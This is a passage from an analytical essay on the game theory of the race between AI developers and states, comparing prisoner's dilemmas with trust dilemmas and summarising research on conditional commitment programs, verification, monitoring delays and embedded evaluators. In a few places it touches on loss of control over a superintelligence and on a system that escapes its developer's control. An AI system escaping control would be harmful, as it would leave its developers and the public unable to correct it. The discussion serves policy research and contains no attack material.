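The scheme needs a buyer who can't influence the developers. The developers must not make other commitments before the sale, and the price must not change their beliefs about each other, so the money might have to stay in escrow until they have chosen. This seems feasible for an ordinary commercial dispute, but it is harder to imagine who would buy a claim on two thirds of the future from two states, or how the buyer would collect.

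Choosing between several safe improvements can also start a new dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes and searched them for various kinds of safe improvement. Allowing payments made improvements more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one, because they could then argue over how to divide the gains.

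### A clear leader, or more than two developers

Equal rivals at least have an obvious fair division. Suppose instead that A is ahead and wins 80% of the time when both developers act alike. If both Wait and the winner keeps everything, A gets 72 points and B gets 18. If both Rush, A gets 24 and B gets 6. There are now several divisions that someone could call fair:

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff |
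|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45 | 45 |
| Equal gains over both Rushing | 54 | 36 |
| Shares in proportion to the chance of winning | 72 | 18 |

Both developers prefer all three rules to a race in which both Rush. But if A commits to the last rule and B to the first, they demand a total of 117 points when only 90 are available. B's threat to Rush is stronger than its position suggests, because A would lose 48 points in a breakdown, compared with the division A wants, and B would lose only 12.

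A lead can make a safe improvement possible where there was none, though the leader may get all of the benefit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld change symmetric chicken so that one player gets 6 points instead of 5 when the other backs down. With payments, the game now has a safe improvement that preserves the incentives, but only the favoured player ever gains from it. The other player therefore has little reason to help set up such a scheme, though no reason to object to it.

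Developers' demands are more likely to conflict when there are more developers. Suppose each developer independently has a 20% chance of insisting on more than its share, and an agreement fails if at least two of them do. The chance of failure is 4% with two developers, 10% with three and 26% with five.

DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their proofs to any number of players, since each player can treat all the others as a single opponent. But a program renegotiates only if every other program does too, so if one developer refuses, all of them return to their original programs. The others could write an agreement that excludes the developer that refused, but they would then be Waiting while a rival was free to Rush.

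## Whether the AI race has the payoffs the mechanism needs

The remedies so far assume that a developer would Rush even if it were certain that its rival would Wait. Some sceptics doubt that the AI race is like this. If Rushing is dangerous enough, each developer already wants to Wait as long as the other does. It then needs evidence about the other developer more than it needs a device that binds either of them.

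### When Waiting is already the best reply

In the example race, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.6 if one developer Rushes alone. Suppose it is 0.5 instead, and nothing else changes. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B Waits | B Rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A Waits | 45, 45 | 10, 40 |
| A Rushes | 40, 10 | 15, 15 |

A now loses 5 points by Rushing if B Waits, but gains 5 points by Rushing if B also Rushes. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. The game has two equilibria, one where both developers Wait and one where both Rush, and both developers prefer the first. A expects to do better by Waiting if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to Wait.

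A lock on A's program matters much less here. Once B has irrevocably chosen to Wait, A would get 40 points by overruling its program and 45 by leaving it alone. A still has to find out whether B will Wait. Reading B's program would help, but satellite photographs or a trusted inspector might do just as well.

The example race also treats catastrophe as no worse than losing, since a developer gets 0 in both cases. Suppose catastrophe is worse than losing by x points. Rushing raises the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points whatever the rival does, so this lowers A's expected payoff by 0.3x points, while Rushing otherwise gains A only 3. If x is more than 10, a tenth of the prize, A should Wait even if it is certain that B will Rush, and the developers need no agreement. Most people would probably say that human extinction is worse than losing by much more than 10 points. The race is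 a prisoner's dilemma only for developers that disagree, or that think Rushing adds less danger than it does in the example.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument about the United States and China. They grant the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build a superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. On those assumptions, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous:

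- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the data centres before the project is finished.
- A system that can defeat the strongest armies would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The rapid progress needed to get so far ahead would leave little time for safety.
- Whoever controlled the system would have enormous power at home, which could end democracy there.

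A state could avoid an attack if its rival hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep its project secret, which is hard when the project needs huge data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so, so they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

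They agree that a credible conditional commitment by one state would be enough to get the other to cooperate. But they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They prefer verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each state see whether the other is complying. Their doubt makes sense for public statements and treaties, because a government can still change its mind. The objection would not apply to a program that nobody could overrule, but a state that feared for its survival would try very hard to keep a way of overruling it.

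The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that proves compliance also tends to reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an easier case, because inspectors could tell the largest training centres apart from ordinary uses of AI, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

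One of their examples shows how a race can start anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it builds one. Verification would change its decision only by reducing that 20% to less than 10%.

### How dangerous racing has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to the writer Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the essay's model, both sides get 0 if neither builds a superintelligence. If someone builds one and keeps control, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides lose D.

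If the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative if q is greater than W/(W + D). Ash's 50% threshold is therefore right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

According to the essay, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses when both sides hold back. But it does affect how much each side has to trust the other. If q is 20% and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the side would have to be about 62% sure.

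The model also compares winning with a world in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence. One commenter objected that building one quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way might accept quite a high risk. The same commenter thought losing might be less terrible than people fear, since winners and losers may share many values, which would make it easier for both sides to hold back. Grace (2026) argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish.

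*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a laggard. Each state either pauses, which makes its system safe, or races, which gives it a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by C. A state that races against a paused rival is more likely to win. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states.

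| Setting | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, winner fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, winner less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the value, winner fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, somebody always builds superintelligence, and the only uncertainty is who. But they describe the difference between the first two rows as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

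A clear lead creates a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing, C is 2, and the other settings match the first row. The leader then does better by pausing even if the laggard races. The laggard can predict this, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. More trust doesn't prevent it, because the laggard already trusts the leader to pause.

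If the leader made a conditional commitment to race unless the laggard paused, the laggard would get about 0.12 by pausing and −0.20 by racing, so it would do better to pause. Linking their decisions would therefore help in at least one case where the leader prefers to pause even without the commitment.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are good evidence of public concern, but much weaker evidence of how a president would weigh a 15% risk of losing control against losing to a rival.

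### Models in which competition causes early deployment

Economists and policy researchers have also built models in which developers do hurry against their common interest. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get both kinds of game from one model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

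Suppose the first country to reach AGI gets 100 points, the second gets 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. Accelerating alone gains a country 24 points on average, because it raises the chance of getting the extra 80 points from 50% to 80%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 24 points and a trust dilemma if it is above 24.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country causes the whole cost, and they list this among the assumptions that could change the result. Under this assumption, a second country adds no danger by accelerating too, so it always does best to follow. In the example race, each developer that Rushes adds its own danger, so a developer that greatly fears catastrophe might Wait even if no other developer does.

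In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each follows grim trigger, so it accelerates for good once the other does. If their choices don't affect their payoffs before AGI arrives, this threat deters acceleration when the shared cost is greater than 24 times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The shared cost must therefore exceed 2.4 if that chance is 10%, and 21.6 if it is 90%.

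So while AGI is far off, repeated play can replace a conditional program, as long as each country can see the other accelerate. The threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

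*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of doom. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm could have a reason to race if its rivals would otherwise reach AGI first and expose it to the same danger. The model would be less worrying if some safety work also made systems better products, because spending on safety would then slow a firm down less.

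Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, mergers, limits on resources, and a cautious public developer can each help in some cases. *The Suicide Region* (2025) instead proposes liability, and calculates how much of the cost of ruin a firm would have to bear to prefer waiting. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so firms would have to pay in advance, perhaps through insurance.

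*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each deploy an AI system now or later. A company that waits can test its system privately, but the tests are imperfect. Deploying shows for certain whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The company pays for only part of any harm, and the first to deploy gets a larger share of the market.

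If private tests are good, the companies would earn the most if both held back, but each may deploy early to get ahead. This early deployment is more likely when their systems are similar. If company A's system is safe, company B's probably is too, so A can expect a competitor and has more to gain from a head start. If private tests are poor, each company may instead hold back too long, because it would rather let the other deploy first and learn from the other's mistakes.

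The outcome also depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. As that chance rises, Choi and colleagues find first a race to deploy, then too little deployment, and finally a region where both companies rightly hold back. In some cases the race is only one of several equilibria, and fear of missing out keeps the companies in it, much as in a trust dilemma. These results assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system, so they apply better to a faulty chatbot than to a system that escapes its developer's control.

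Which game the developers are in depends on how they value winning and how dangerous they think rushing is, so no model can settle it. They may also disagree, and so have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the original example race, and B has those of the trust dilemma. Honest information about A would only show B that A is going to Rush. But if B submits DupocBot, A gets 45 points by Waiting and 15 by Rushing, so A Waits. A developer that uses a conditional program doesn't need to know which game its rival thinks it is playing. This is a good reply to the claim that linked decisions solve the wrong problem.

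### Whether monitoring is enough

If developers mainly need assurance, they might get it by watching each other instead of reading each other's programs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Racing to Ruin*. In the model, two companies advance a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops can't restart. Better technology raises a company's profits, and a rival's progress lowers them. A disaster that ends all profits can happen as long as at least one company is still developing.

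Suppose first that each company sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race then never goes past a ceiling, the level of technology at which the extra profit from a little more no longer justifies the extra risk, even for a company whose rival has stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither needs a binding program.

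But the ceiling can be dangerously high. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the formulas put it at about 3.5 units of time, when the chance of disaster is 78%. If the companies could bind themselves to stop together at the time best for both, they would stop after 1 unit, when the chance is 22%. Without a binding agreement, they go further because each tries to take market share from the other, which brings them no combined gain. Perfect monitoring ends this race, but a conditional commitment could end it much sooner.

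### Stopping first, and the three regions of trust

Now suppose a company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the company that stopped first loses ground, and disaster can still strike. If the average delay is long enough, one equilibrium is for both companies to race until disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, where disaster strikes after an average of 1 unit of time if the race continues, this equilibrium exists if the average delay is longer than 15 units.

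With a shorter delay, the companies in this example always stop eventually. Both want the race to end, but each would rather stop second and holds out in the hope that the other will give in, which Fudenberg and Koh call a war of attrition. When monitoring is fast, the expected time they spend past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

A company may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and define trust as the probability that the rival is rational. They find three regions:

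- **Low trust:** both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust:** there is one equilibrium in which rational companies stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- **High trust:** two rational companies are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium, and the limit on that probability falls quickly as trust rises.

The table gives the boundaries in their example, calculated from their formulas.

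| Average delay | Low trust is below | High trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 units | 10.9% | 12.6% |

These boundaries are low because, in this example, a safe end to the race is worth over eight times as much as continuing to race. With an average delay of 2 units and 50% trust, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%.

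Faster detection lowers the second boundary but raises the first. It helps a company that stops first, because a rational rival finds out sooner and follows. But it harms a plan to stop together on an agreed date. Each company is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. Faster detection strengthens the temptation by shortening the wait for confirmation.

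With trust at about 8%, the companies can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is shorter than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the race can end. Two governments that improved their monitoring from poor to fairly good could therefore make things worse.

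A company that monitors its rival learns that the rival has stopped, but by reading the rival's program it can also learn whether the rival would stop if the company itself did. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, monitoring shortens the delay and reading raises trust, and raising trust never moves the companies towards the low region. Reading also lets the companies check before the agreed date, so neither has to keep racing in order to check.

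A real company can restart its research after its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model omits this possibility, which they leave for later work. A program would face the same difficulty and would need a lock to prevent a restart.

### Knowing a rival's progress and knowing its intentions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose race model Bova and colleagues later used, found in 2016 that companies can take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. Suppose two companies each consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The lead averages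 0.2, which raises the average chance of disaster to 80%.

Later work qualifies this result. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as an example of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh show that seeing a rival stop can end a race that would otherwise continue. Roussel and colleagues still expect that uncertainty about the size of a lead would make a moratorium easier, but they haven't modelled this effect.

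These findings concern different kinds of knowledge, one about a rival's progress and the other about its intentions. Learning that B is three months behind may tempt A to take less care over safety to stay ahead, while learning that B will Wait if A Waits gives A a reason to Wait. A short deployment program could reveal a developer's intention without revealing its progress if the program's only input about safety was a pass or fail from an inspector. Giving a rival the whole AI system to simulate would reveal both, and might make the race more dangerous before making it safer.

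### Conditional offers and outside evaluators

The heads of some AI companies have suggested that they would favor a pause if their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

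Amodei's preference fits either game, since developers in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer everyone Waiting to everyone Rushing. Hassabis's answer is more informative, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would Rush if it knew that its rivals would Wait. But nothing holds him to that answer, so he could have given it even if he would Rush.

A company could make such an offer more believable by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company and can examine its unreleased systems. This differs from a conditional program in several ways:

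| | Public conditional offer | Embedded evaluator | Conditional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders inspect | Statements and visible conduct | Unreleased systems, test results and working practices | The rule that decides when to deploy |
| Who checks | Rivals and the public | The evaluator | The rival's program or inspectors |
| What follows a breach | Whatever rivals decide | A report, and whatever others do about it | The rival's program Rushes |

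An evaluator can find out what a company is doing now, including things its deployment program would never show, such as a second system in another building. But the evaluator can't guarantee what the company will do next year, and the company might withdraw access when it mattered most. Reporting a breach has no effect unless someone acts on the report. If evaluators worked at only one company, they could reassure its rivals but couldn't tell that company what its rivals were doing.

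Evaluators at both companies could send each program signed messages saying whether the other company was keeping to the agreement, and each program could Wait only while the evaluators confirmed that it was. The programs would then have facts they can't discover by reading code, and they would supply the response to a violation, which evaluators can't guarantee. The companies would still have to trust the evaluators, who would become obvious targets for bribery and threats.

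### Whether the mechanism would arrive in time

A short program that decides when to deploy needs no new technology, and language models from 2025 can already predict fairly well what simple strategies will do from their code. Developers would find it much harder to prove that the program controls every copy of the system, and to agree on who supplies the safety results. For that they would need inspectors, secure computers and probably help from their governments, which could take longer to arrange than they have in a race.

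An AI agent that negotiates by reading another advanced system's code has to reason reliably about that system, which makes it an advanced system itself. Its developer has to decide whether it is safe to use before it can help with any agreement, and a developer in a hurry may decide badly. At most, such agents can govern deployments that come after their own. Leake's pledge postpones the judging until after the race, but developers have to act on the pledge before any superintelligence exists.

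The model by Abraham and colleagues suggests that ordinary diplomacy can work while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because countries can restrain each other by watching and threatening to accelerate. This threat weakens as AGI gets closer, and countries then need a binding commitment, which a program could provide. They would have to agree on the program early, while the threat still works, and have it running before the last few rounds.

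Faster research would give inspectors less time to discover a breach. Rodriguez expects automation to let a company do several months of work in one. If so, a breach that took inspectors a month to discover would give the cheating company a lead of several months, so monitoring that is fast enough today could be too slow by the time it is needed.
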